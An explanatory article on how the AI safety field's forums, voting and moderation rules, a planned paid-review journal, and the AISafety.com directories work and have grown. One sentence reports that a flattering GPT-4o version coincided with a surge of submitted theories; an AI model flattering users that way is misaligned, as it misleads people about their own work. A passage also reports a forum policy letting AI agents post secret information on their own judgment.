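# Forums, directories, career services and advocacy groups in AI safety: what they do, how they have grown and what can go wrong

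## What holds the AI safety field together, and where did it come from?

AI safety is the research, policy work and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It developed mostly on the web, around a handful of forums, whereas most scientific fields develop in university departments, with journals and conferences to sort good work from bad. Training programmes, volunteer-run directories and campaign groups followed, and a small group of donors has paid for much of it.

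People disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, which counts a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. A study of biased hiring software would then count as much as a study of whether a future system could escape human control. They find that this definition does not match how people in the field talk. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the community produces knowledge, notes that observers often contrast AI safety with "AI ethics", a label for researchers and activists who concentrate on well-documented present harms. On the forums and in the training programmes, "AI safety" usually has the narrower meaning, centred on catastrophic risk from advanced systems.

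Alignment is the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains an early plain statement of the difficulty: a machine may get "stuck on some proxy for the real goal", and such failures become more devastating as machines become more capable. For example, a company that wants a truthful assistant and trains it on users' ratings may end up with one that flatters users. The researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, a nonprofit, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute.

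Two overlapping movements supplied many of the early people and much of the money. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, and a few related blogs, and many of its members live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Effective altruism (EA) tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. As Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* recounts, effective altruists began with malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation, and later put existential risk from AI among their chief concerns. They make up a small part of global health work but dominate AI safety, partly because they took it up so early. (Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025.)

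Both movements often talk about field-building. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*, a topic page on effective altruism's main discussion site, applies the term to any effort to grow, shape or improve AI safety "as an intellectual community". 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice, defines it more concretely as recruiting and training skilled people and creating the infrastructure that speeds them up, which is a separate job from doing the research.

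### From a mailing list to the Alignment Forum

The field's first gathering place was SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), a mailing list Yudkowsky set up to discuss superintelligent AI, threats to human survival and transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human biological limits. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky found the other members' reasoning poor, tried and failed to teach people Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence), and withdrew to do AI safety research himself. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he decided to teach the reasoning skills the research needed until there was a lasting culture in which he could do research and keep finding and training new researchers. If the site's own history is right,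 LessWrong was meant from the beginning partly to recruit AI safety researchers.

The teaching started in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky wrote chiefly with the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009 he used his posts there as the first content for a new community blog, LessWrong (the EA Forum puts the founding in early March). A Harry Potter fan fiction that he began in 2010 brought in many readers; in a 2013 survey, a quarter of respondents had found the site that way. LessWrong was busiest between 2011 and 2013. Then prominent writers left for their own blogs, more of the community's activity moved offline to the Bay Area, and by 2015 the site had only a fraction of its earlier activity. A full-time team relaunched the site on new software in late 2017, and activity recovered. In 2021 the team became Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that still runs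 the site.

Meanwhile, technical researchers got their own site on 18 March 2015, when MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public. It was for mathematical work on how an idealized agent should reason, make decisions and accept correction. *Welcome new contributors*, the forum's opening post, says that many early users came from LessWrong or from a closed email group on decision theory. The separate site was motivated partly by embarrassment, because academics directed to LessWrong had wondered why people there were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter alongside decision theory, as the LessWrong thread *New forum for MIRI research* records.

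The new forum was much more restrictive. Its moderators could close discussions of effective altruism, general futurism, or even ordinary advances in machine learning. One commenter in the LessWrong thread called this an ivory tower, arguing that theory and practice advance together. The commenter said that a recommendation engine at Google or Facebook was already showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics, and that making even that system respect its creators' values would be real progress. Someone working with MIRI replied that it was hard to say much about safety on a real computer before making progress on the easier version of the problem, which assumes unlimited computing power.

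Early versions of two other activities date from the same year. MIRI ran a summer fellows programme with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, to help computer scientists and mathematicians contribute to alignment research (MIRI, *An Astounding Year*, 2015). An open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), brought the subject to mainstream AI researchers. Nearly 7,000 people had signed it by the time it went to press, including many fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

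The Agent Foundations Forum lasted about three years. The LessWrong team announced a beta version of its successor, the AI Alignment Forum, on 10 July 2018 and launched the full site on 29 October. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* gives the reasons for the change: the old site was hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to enter, and agent foundations was only one of several approaches whose researchers needed to be in touch with each other. Anyone could read the new site, but only members could post on it directly. Each post also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, presented this as a way to give specialists room for high-level discussion while newcomers could still learn, take part and get noticed. The forum opened with between 50 and 100 members. As it neared its third anniversary, it had several hundred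 contributors and about 2,000 posts, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*.

Most of the other institutions are newer. The EA Forum's list of field-building posts includes announcements of a Harvard student group in June 2022, aisafety.training (a directory of training programmes) in January 2023, and a map of the field's organizations in April 2023, with a second version two years later. Campaign groups, which press the public and legislators for limits on AI, are among the newest.

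### Why the field did not simply join the universities

Until quite recently, most academics dismissed AI safety as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared the feeling to being suspicious of someone who is trying to recruit you to a religion. Academic publishing was also too slow for researchers who expect human-level AI within a couple of years. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, said Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, and he likened three months in frontier AI to three years elsewhere. The field was also small, with only a few dozen people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours.

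The Alignment Forum's founders wrote in their statement of purpose, reproduced on the EA Forum, that they aimed to avert catastrophe from unaligned AI. They thought this would require coordinating many researchers who worked in many organizations and took significantly different approaches. Twenty years earlier, they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference. But they thought an online forum, with its "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review", was a more promising way for the field to develop good standards and methods. It could also bring in new researchers.

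It is hard to say how much of the separation was exclusion and how much was preference. Krueger reported in 2023 that when he asked AI safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, they answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. None of these answers is a complaint about rejection. Academics also had some reason to keep their distance from the forums. Krueger wrote that claims made on LessWrong lead some established researchers to conclude that its users are very confident but know little.

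The original reasons have since weakened. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. In 2026 part of the community began building a journal, an option the Alignment Forum's founders had passed over. The Alignment Journal's organizers grant that online distribution is extremely rapid, but they find feedback on forums uneven and often lacking deep expert review except for the most popular work. By their account, forums have delivered the speed promised in 2018 but not the comprehensive review. They are promoting a rival venue, which is a reason to discount their criticism somewhat. Still, they published their plans on LessWrong, and several of the journal's editors and advisers have Alignment Forum profiles.

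The Alignment Journal's design keeps some of the forum's practices. The journal plans to pay reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 a paper, to let anyone volunteer to review a submission, and to publish a reviewer's summary of strengths and weaknesses alongside each accepted paper. By about September 2026 it had eight senior editors and was inviting its first papers, with open submissions planned for October.

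### Four functions, and one student

Together, the field's institutions do four jobs. The first is publishing and discussion, which happen on forums. A researcher can post a result the day she finishes it, and readers' votes and moderators' decisions determine how many people see it. The second is compiling directories, including maps of organizations, lists of courses and job boards, because the field has no departments to publish a prospectus. The third is training and placement, which covers introductory courses, research fellowships under a mentor, and career advice. The fourth is campaigning to people outside the field, especially voters and legislators.

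*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* groups forums and career advice together as "online community-building", and treats building the community and producing its knowledge as activities that strengthen each other.

Ania is a third-year computer science student in Kraków. After seeing a campaign group's video about AI risk, she looks for something more detailed and finds LessWrong. (Real newcomers who introduced themselves on its welcome page had come through the Harry Potter story, reading about interpretability, or a chatbot's recommendation.) After some months of reading, she writes a post about her attempt to reproduce a published result on a small open model. Moderators screen what new users write, and they approve her post. A commenter finds a mistake in her method, and she corrects it. A member of the Alignment Forum then promotes the post to that site, where researchers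 who had never heard of her read it.

Ania would now like to do this for a living but doesn't know who might pay her. A directory shows her the organizations, the courses and the nearest local group. She picks an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, which employers seem to like. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) asked 38 leaders of AI safety organizations about hiring, including how applicants could build their skills. BlueDot's courses topped the list of programmes mentioned more than once, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Ania's first application fails. Her second, which points to the forum post as a sample of her work, succeeds.

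*How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises people in her position to expect about a year of study and job-hunting, and to look for work through personal contacts more than job boards. After about that long, a former colleague of her mentor needs an engineer, remembers the post and hires her. A friend from the BlueDot course decides that political will is scarcer than research and joins a campaign group, where he makes videos.

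Ania may never have dealt with Coefficient Giving, but *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of its staff, lists BlueDot and MATS among the projects Coefficient Giving has funded, along with 80,000 Hours and university groups.

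## How do LessWrong and the Alignment Forum decide what gets read?

Ania's post reached researchers because a moderator approved it, readers voted for it and a member of the Alignment Forum promoted it. It could have stalled at any of these steps. Most of the rules for them are public, so we can trace a post's path in some detail.

### Getting past the moderators

LessWrong's moderators read every new user's first post and first comment before it goes live. According to the site's *New User's Guide*, they look for, among other things, a clear introduction, a grasp of the site's basic ideas about probability and evidence, and some sign that the author knows what others have already written there on the subject. A newcomer may attack a view that is common on the site, but the post is more likely to be approved if it answers the existing arguments for that view. Standards are higher for posts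 about AI because so many people now arrive wanting to discuss it, so beginners in AI safety face the strictest screening. Standards are much lower in the open threads, which are regular pages for questions and half-formed ideas.

Rejected submissions go to a public page, without the author's name, where other users can check the moderators' decisions. Moderators first approve new users provisionally and watch their next few submissions. The software flags anyone whose score turns negative or who has several downvoted submissions in a row. New users also start with a limit on how often they can write, according to LessWrong's commenting guidance.

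LessWrong's moderators describe their approach in the site's FAQ as something like case law. They decide situations as they come up and write up their reasons, without a detailed rulebook. They can warn users, slow them down, ban them, or take away their votes. Established authors have some of the same powers. Anyone with 50 karma (the score that users earn from readers' votes) can delete comments on their own personal posts. With 2,000 karma, they can do so on front-page posts too. They can also ban a critic from commenting on anything they write. A public log records deletions and bans, but authors still have much more control over criticism than an academic author has over a referee's report.

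### What a vote is worth

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the site asks them to treat an upvote as meaning "I want to see more of this". That is a different thing from "this is correct", and it matters later, when people compare karma to peer review. A user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written, and it determines how much their own votes count. One click gives an ordinary vote, and holding the button down gives a strong one. The site's documentation, by jimrandomh and other contributors, lists the weights. These are the main steps:

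| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A user's strong vote gains five points from their first 1,000 karma, but the next five points require another 49,000.

Users have argued about this system for years. Its defenders say that on most other sites, new accounts arrive whenever a discussion gets popular and decide the vote, so the total is a poor measure of what experienced users think. Critics reply that a few strong votes can outweigh many ordinary ones, and that only the restraint of heavy voters limits this. Heavy votes are also not very anonymous, because if a comment's score suddenly drops by ten during an exchange between two people, it is fairly obvious who cast the vote.

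The EA Forum also gives users with more karma stronger votes, and some users there worry that this entrenches groupthink. One defender replied that posts voted below zero usually deserve it. This is weak evidence, because someone who shares the majority's taste would say the same whether or not that taste was good.

Comments have a second score for agreement, which LessWrong introduced as an experiment in 2022 and the EA Forum later copied. A reader can upvote a comment for a good argument and separately mark that she disagrees with it. Posts have only one score, so a reader who finds a post interesting but wrong can't record both judgments, and others can't tell from a low total whether voters found the post dull or mistaken. The *New User's Guide* asks people to judge posts by quality too, but readers can't tell from the total whether voters do.

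### The front page, with an example

Moderators classify each new post as spam, a personal blog post or a front-page post. A front-page post should be broadly relevant to the site's topics, not depend on recent news, and be written to explain more than to persuade. Personal posts can be about anything, including community disputes, but the main list hides them unless a reader changes a setting.

The main list balances karma against age. According to LessWrong's FAQ, it uses the same formula as Hacker News, a technology news site. In its usual form that formula is

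(*p* − 1) / (*t* + 2)^1.8

where *p* is the post's score and *t* its age in hours. The score on the top pulls a post up, and the age on the bottom pulls it down faster and faster.

Suppose Ania and a well-known researcher publish equally good posts at the same time, and twelve people upvote each post. Most of Ania's readers are, like her, fairly new. Nine of them cast ordinary votes worth 1 point each, two with more than 1,000 karma cast ordinary votes worth 2 each, and one with 250 karma casts a strong vote worth 4. Her total is 17.

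The researcher's followers have been on the site longer. Three cast ordinary votes worth 1 point each and six cast ordinary votes worth 2 each, which adds up to 15. Three colleagues with 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 karma cast strong votes worth 8, 9 and 10, which brings the total to 42.

With twelve votes each, Ania's post has a score of 17 and the researcher's has 42. Under the formula, Ania's post at ten hours old ranks level with the researcher's at about eighteen hours old. The researcher's post therefore stays visible for longer and collects more votes. One strong downvote from someone with 25,000 karma would also remove a larger share of Ania's score, 59% compared with 24% of the researcher's.

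The calculation doesn't use the author's own karma, so the totals would have been equal if the same twelve people had voted on both posts. The advantage comes entirely from who notices a post in its first hours, and an established author can expect to be noticed by people whose votes count for more.

Timing also matters for comments. In a reply to the FAQ, one user pointed out that readers see the highest-scoring comments first, so good early comments keep collecting votes while good late ones stay at the bottom. The user proposed ranking comments by (upvotes + *a*) / (views since posting + *b*), with *a*/*b* set to the average number of upvotes per view. A new comment would start at the average, then rise or fall as people read it. A member of the site's team promised to raise the idea with the others.

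The ranking formula determines less of what people read than it used to, because in 2025 the developers added a feed to the front page that picks out recent discussion and items from the archive that a given user might want to read. By the end of that year Habryka, who runs Lightcone, was not entirely happy with the feed and thought it showed too many old posts.

### Curation and the yearly review

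Each week the moderators curate about three front-page posts that they find especially well written, insightful or important, and email them to a mailing list. Votes have no formal role in this choice. The list had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically more than half of them opened the email, so being curated can bring a newcomer more readers than any realistic number of votes.

In the yearly review, users vote on which of a year's posts have held up, after at least another year has passed. The results for 2023, for example, came out in February 2025. The delay corrects some of the problems with early votes, since any initial excitement about a post has had time to fade. The review can't do much to help a good post that nobody noticed.

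Inkhaven, a residency held in November 2025 at Lighthaven, Lightcone's campus in Berkeley, offers some evidence about what earns karma. Its 41 participants paid to live there for the month and publish something every day. They wrote about 212 of that month's 748 LessWrong posts. Their posts averaged 50 karma against 27.8 for everyone else's and took 11 of the top 20 places, so an Inkhaven post was about three times as likely as any other to reach the top 20. Lightcone takes this as a sign of quality, which may well be right, since these were practised writers. But they also spent the month in the same building as one another and Lightcone's staff, who were likely to read their posts and whose votes may have carried more weight than average. This could also explain the higher karma, and the averages don't show which explanation is right.

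### Who gets into the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum applies a second filter to much of the same material. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, only about 50 to 100 members could post there directly and promote work from LessWrong in 2021, three years after the launch. The forum usually offers membership only after several existing members are excited about what a person has written. Being a professional alignment researcher who does very good work is not enough on its own.

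Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit work directly to the Alignment Forum. Moderators promise to decide within three days and to give at least one sentence of explanation if they refuse. In the meantime, the post appears on LessWrong, where moderators can see how Alignment Forum members respond to it. When a member votes on a post that appears on both sites, the vote changes both its LessWrong score and a separate Alignment Forum score, which LessWrong marks with an omega.

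The Alignment Forum's administrators would rather miss some good posts than let in many weak ones. Members' tastes partly determine which posts count as good. In a poll during the 2018 test period, 34 users rated new theoretical research highest, at 4.4 out of 5, followed by machine learning research at 4.2. They rated ordinary forecasting of when human-level AI might arrive at 2.2.

The process is less orderly than the FAQ suggests. In an older LessWrong thread, *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, an administrator admitted that for a while nobody had paid much attention to promoting posts or adding members. The administrator had recently gone through a backlog of applications ahead of an event at MIRI's summer fellows programme and approved three or four people. People could get in by writing good LessWrong comments that members then promoted, by doing alignment work that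 the administrator knew and thought was good, or by coming to the right event. The last two favour people who already have connections. One member has also said that they promote posts haphazardly and rarely promote one they didn't already know about. A post can therefore be missing from the Alignment Forum without anyone there having read it and thought it was bad.

### Twice the readers, three times the submissions

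LessWrong had its biggest year so far in 2025, with about 4.2 million users and 22 million page views, according to its own Google Analytics figures. The number of users almost doubled from 2024, while sessions and page views rose by around 65%, so the average user viewed somewhat fewer pages.

Submissions of new material more than tripled, and much of it broke the site's rules on text from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Chatbots also brought some of the visitors, since they now send hundreds or thousands of people a day to LessWrong as a good place to talk about AI. Rejections jumped in March 2025, which Habryka blamed on the release of an unusually flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Presumably, people submit more theories when a model tells them their theories are brilliant. The developers rebuilt the moderators' tools, which cut processing time by about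 40%. If that applies to each submission, handling three times as many would still take 80% more work.

LessWrong's first policy on AI-generated text dates from early 2025. It barred first-time writers from using any. Established users could use an AI as an assistant if they added significant value, checked everything, vouched for the result and avoided typical chatbot style. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. They could also put raw AI text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open.

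The policy also covers AI agents, which need a human collaborator who puts real thought into the post and vouches for it. The one exception is an agent that has information that is not widely known and believes, after careful thought, that publishing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely. Such an agent may post alone, even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret.

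In March 2026 the moderators tightened and clarified the rules for people. They acknowledged that the ban on chatbot style had amounted to a ban on AI text, and that they had enforced it fairly consistently against new users but "very inconsistently" against existing ones. According to LessWrong's announcement, authors must now put "LLM output" in a special block that names the model. LLM output includes text that a person wrote and an LLM substantially revised, and text that an LLM wrote and a person revised. The rule exempts text that an LLM only lightly edited, code, and facts or arguments that authors found with an LLM's help but put into their own words. Software now scans posts by established users as well as newcomers and automatically rejects those that score above a threshold. The moderators also lowered that threshold.

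Their reason is that a sentence can serve as testimony. When someone writes "I was surprised by this result", a reader learns how a person who knows the subject reacted and can ask that person why. If an LLM wrote the sentence, it may be that nobody was surprised, and the author may not even believe the claim. One moderator partly disagreed and was more concerned that authors who publish a sentence are vouching that it is worth reading. This moderator wanted the blocks to look like quotations so that readers who were skimming wouldn't mistake them for the main text.

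Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the rule covered how he works. He dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose using samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. He listed four of his posts, several of them popular, that he thought he would have had to label. The moderators replied that all four were fine, since the detector had scored them zero and they hadn't meant the rule to cover cleaned-up dictation.

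That was probably a sensible outcome, but it means the rule is not enforced quite as written. An author who reads the text literally will label more than one who relies on the detector. Habryka doesn't trust authors to judge whether they stand behind AI-edited text, and reported that users with high karma also get this wrong, though less often than new users. He offered to check individual cases before publication.

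Since July 2026, the EA Forum has automatically labelled posts using the score from Pangram, a commercial AI detector that its moderators found remarkably accurate (EA Forum, 2026). It had previously asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but found that some wrote needless disclosures while others posted barely edited AI text and claimed to have revised it substantially. A false positive on the EA Forum gives an author an unwanted label, whereas on LessWrong it can keep the post off the site, at least until the author appeals.

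### Is this peer review?

The Alignment Forum's FAQ lists "distributed rating of quality" among the advantages of a forum and describes it as peer review. The forums do better than academic review in some respects but hardly attempt other parts of its job.

A regular user can publish on the forums within minutes, while a conference takes months. AI may shrink that gap. In an article on automation, the Alignment Journal's organizers describe a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, which gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review in under 24 hours, for less than $1 a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, and one of the largest gaps was in finding technical errors. The AI was weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important, and only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

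The depth of forum review varies widely. Some posts attract long, expert criticism within a day, while others get through with serious mistakes, even when moderators have selected them for curation. For example, LessWrong curated a post on solar storms that its author had researched with help from LLMs. Some time later, a user named Jeffrey Heninger showed the post to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was mostly wrong. A moderator who had defended the curation then conceded that the post probably contained more errors than was acceptable, but still tentatively thought its main thesis was fine.

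An academic referee with the right background would probably have caught the problem with the physics before publication. But the criticism appeared in public, where any reader of the post can find it, while a journal's readers rarely see the referees' comments. The AI policy would not have helped, because it covers who wrote the text and leaves the research to the author.

Uneven review is perhaps the more serious weakness. At a conference, every paper sent for review gets reviewers, even if they are rushed and not very motivated. On a forum, a technical post with no comments may be correct, wrong in a way that nobody has pointed out, or unread, and a reader can't tell which. The Alignment Journal's organizers complain that universities regard forum review as informal, so an expert who spends a day critiquing an argument on LessWrong gets little credit beyond karma. Conference reviewers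 don't get much more, as most of them work unpaid and anonymously. The organizers also think that reviewing in public makes people less honest and more combative, and that the resulting threads are hard for later readers to follow.

The best argument for the forums is that they teach the field to outsiders, which peer review doesn't try to do. By Lightcone's account, learning enough about alignment from public material to contribute was basically impossible in 2017, or took more than 200 hours, because so much of the knowledge passed through private conversations with a few researchers. By 2020, a newcomer could do it in 20 to 30 hours by reading the best posts. Those are Lightcone's own estimates, but Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, made a similar assessment in 2020, writing that the Alignment Forum had "improved our pedagogic materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

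That is a thirtyfold improvement, but the result is still poor. One newcomer who found the forum's FAQ in late 2021 began with the first item on its introductory reading list, a series called *Embedded Agency*, and found it a confusing way into the subject. The same reader suggested adding links to introductory courses, and another pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability. The administrators agreed that it needed updating and said they had been meaning to do it.

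### A journal that pays its reviewers

The organizers of the planned Alignment Journal want to keep the speed of the forums while making sure that someone qualified reads each paper closely. They mainly want work that improves scientific and conceptual understanding of alignment, which they think machine learning conferences neglect in favour of better benchmark scores. They don't intend to take replications of experiments at first, and they are wary of very speculative philosophy, so much of what people now post on the forums would stay there.

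The Alignment Journal's organizers plan to use mainly money to encourage good, prompt reviews. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, or double that for an excellent review. They would also earn $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer's abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would then earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The organizers expect to spend around $3,000 a paper on reviewers, which they compare with the $50,000 to $200,000 it costs to produce a typical research paper in the United States.

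They list several ways that paying reviewers could go wrong. Reviewers may quarrel over whether their work was "excellent", or suspect that editors pay more for favourable reviews. Editors might reward their friends. Outsiders may see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some of the best potential reviewers, such as staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, could not accept payment and would have to settle for a donation to charity.

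The reviewer's abstract is meant to make better use of reviewers' work. Several experts may spend days on a paper, but the public learns only that the journal accepted it. One reviewer would summarize the paper in one to three paragraphs, including how it relates to earlier work and who should read it. Reviewers' names would become public by default once the journal accepts a paper, which would give them some of the credit they don't get now. Authors would not have to agree with the abstract, but they could withdraw the paper if they could not get a change they wanted. The editors hope withdrawals will be rare, but the option gives authors some leverage, and the papers with the most damning abstracts are the most likely to be withdrawn.

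A small trial of paid reviewing has gone reasonably well. For the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, the organizers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for an abstract, or about $850 a paper. They had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but very few did. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies, so payment may need to depend on the whole exchange. When the organizers described the trial, they had not yet paid anyone or asked the participants what they thought. The conference's deadlines may also explain some of the promptness.

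The Alignment Journal plans to be far more permissive about AI than LessWrong, letting authors and reviewers use LLMs as much as they like if they take responsibility for the result. Its organizers argue that a ban would be unenforceable and probably unwise. They expect to use detectors of AI text, but only as a hint to editors, since obviously machine-written papers still tend to be bad. The difference from LessWrong makes some sense, because a reader can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it, while a post about someone's impressions depends on a person having had them.

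The journal would use AI to look for errors that an editor can quickly verify, and to suggest reviewers from neighbouring fields the editors would not have thought of. It may also buy a specialized AI report on each paper, for about $30 each. Human reviewers would see that report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence their reviews.

The Alignment Journal's organizers eventually want to publish papers about a month after submission. They had thought submissions might start as early as April 2026, but the journal was only beginning to invite papers around September.

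## What do the maps and directories of the field show, and what do they leave out?

Ania found her introductory course through a directory. The main directory is AISafety.com, a free website that lists organizations, courses, local groups, events, jobs and funders. It grew out of several volunteer projects.

One of these was an illustrated map of the field, published in 2023. A forum user known as plex started the project, and Nonlinear, a nonprofit that supports AI safety projects, funded it through a bounty, a reward for whoever does the job. The entries came from a public spreadsheet, where anyone could suggest corrections by leaving a comment. When a reader asked who would pay for the map in future, the reply was that there were no plans yet.

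Meanwhile, volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), which builds and maintains online tools for people in AI safety, kept other lists. One, described by plex in *AISafety.community*, covered online and local groups, and another covered training programmes. In May 2024 the volunteers brought the lists together on one site. Elverlin, plex and colleagues (2024) explained in *AISafety.com* that people often told them they had trouble finding the right resources. Søren Elverlin, who runs a long-standing AI safety reading group, had bought the domain in 2017 and covered the costs himself.

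The site now has a small budget of about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), according to *About us*, a draft page for the site from April 2026. This pays for one full-time salary, one part-time salary and other costs such as hosting. More than 30 volunteers do the rest of the work. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $91,000 for Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), out of $34.33 million in total. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. AED also asks the public for donations on its *AISafety.com* donation page.

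*Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) announced the current version of the map on 15 April 2025. Bryce Robertson manages the site and leads AED. The new map has 16 categories, a searchable list of the same entries, and a "graveyard" for projects that have ended. Its data was less open at launch than the first version's, because it had moved from a public spreadsheet to a database that the team was still only considering linking to.

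The rest of the site has grown as well. *New homepage for AI safety resources* reports that the site was redesigned in late 2025 after user research found that many regular visitors knew of only one or two of its ten pages. An eleventh page, added in April 2026 for people who want to start an organization, lists incubators, investors, and fiscal sponsors, which are established charities that receive and manage money for new projects. Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026), in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, credit the idea to Ryan Kidd of MATS, who kept sending the same links to potential founders. They say they added the page because a shortage of organizations seems to be holding the field back, so the choice of pages also reflects the team's view of what the field needs.

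### How an entry gets in

Anyone can propose an entry with a "Suggest listing" button, and the core team decides whether to add it. *Map of AI Safety v2* invites additions and corrections but doesn't give any criteria for including an organization.

The team also finds entries itself, largely by reading the forums. When Trajectory Labs, an office for AI safety work in Toronto, announced itself on the EA Forum, Robertson replied that he had added it to the map. He did the same for Aether, a research group that had posted an update on LessWrong. This is quick and free, but it favours organizations whose staff already post on the forums. A university lab that publishes only in journals depends on somebody else to suggest it.

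Directories of this kind usually go out of date when their makers lose interest. In early 2025 Robertson published a schedule to prevent this:

| Page | Routine checks |
|---|---|
| Events and training | New listings twice a week; dates and deadlines every two weeks |
| Funders | Whether applications are open, every two weeks; full sweep every three months |
| Map | Broken links every month; full sweep every three months |
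| Courses, communities, advisors | Full sweep every three months |
| Volunteer projects | Full sweep every three months; owners asked for updates every six |
| Donation guide | Broken links every three months; full review every six |
| Jobs | Automatic, from 80,000 Hours' job board |

The team seems to keep the map current. Between 7 and 25 March 2026 it added a blog by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and updated the names of at least two research groups. But the map and the communities page together have more than 500 entries. To check them all every three months, the team has to get through about 40 a week on top of its other work, so it can't check each one very thoroughly.

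The communities page, *In-person AI safety communities*, listed roughly 200 groups in March 2026, some of them online, and labelled each by how active it was. Only a handful were labelled "inactive". The groups may be thriving, or some labels may be out of date, since many of the groups are student clubs without a website, and student clubs often fold when their organizers graduate. The schedule lists asking organizers for an update every six months only as a "maybe".

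### What is on the map

On 25 March 2026 the map had 312 entries. Some belong to two or three categories, and this table counts each one under the category that comes first in its listing:

| Category | Entries | Category | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and education | 40 | Advocacy | 16 |
| Empirical research | 34 | Resource | 15 |
| Funding | 33 | Career support | 12 |
| Governance | 31 | Video | 12 |
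| Research support | 25 | Capabilities research | 9 |
| Conceptual research | 23 | Newsletter | 9 |
| Blog | 20 | Forecasting | 8 |
| Strategy | 19 | Podcast | 6 |

Empirical and conceptual research together account for 57 entries, or 18%. Training, career support and research support (which includes shared offices and help with administration) account for 77. Funding has almost as many entries as empirical research. A newcomer could easily conclude that most people in the field work on helping others enter it.

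The number of entries on the map is poor evidence of the field's size, because an entry can represent anything from one person to a large company. Google DeepMind has one entry, and so does John Wentworth, an independent researcher. Some organizations appear several times. 80,000 Hours has four entries, for its job board, its guide to the problem, its podcast and its video channel. AISafety.com and its own pages account for six. Anyone who estimates the size of the field from a list like this has to remove the duplicates and find out how many people work at each place.

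The map's categories also reflect judgments on some disputed questions. The map lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first under "capabilities research", meaning work that makes AI more powerful, and second under "empirical research". Some of their staff would probably reverse that order. The categories describe what an organization does, not the kind of harm it works on, so the map has no "bias and discrimination" area that a reader could notice is empty.

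### Who is missing

Only nine of the map's 57 research entries are university groups or professors, and two of those are Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and the group he runs there. The Stanford Center for AI Safety is not on the map, although its *News & Events* page shows annual meetings in 2024 and 2025 and another planned for October 2026. The communities directory does include Stanford's student group and dozens of others, and universities appear on AISafety.com mainly as places to recruit students.

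SFF's grant list allows another check, since SFF funds the map and works on many of the same problems. In 2025 it recommended about $2.5 million in total for five organizations that were not on the map in March 2026:

- Oxford China Policy Lab ($719,000)
- CivAI ($600,000)
- Encode ($516,000)
- Center for Humane Technology ($468,000)
- Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell ($170,000)

The smallest of these grants is nearly twice AED's own. The team may have left some of these organizations out on purpose, but it is at least as likely that nobody suggested them. For example, the team once left out the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains and funds reporters. When a reader asked whether this was intentional, Robertson said it wasn't and added the center.

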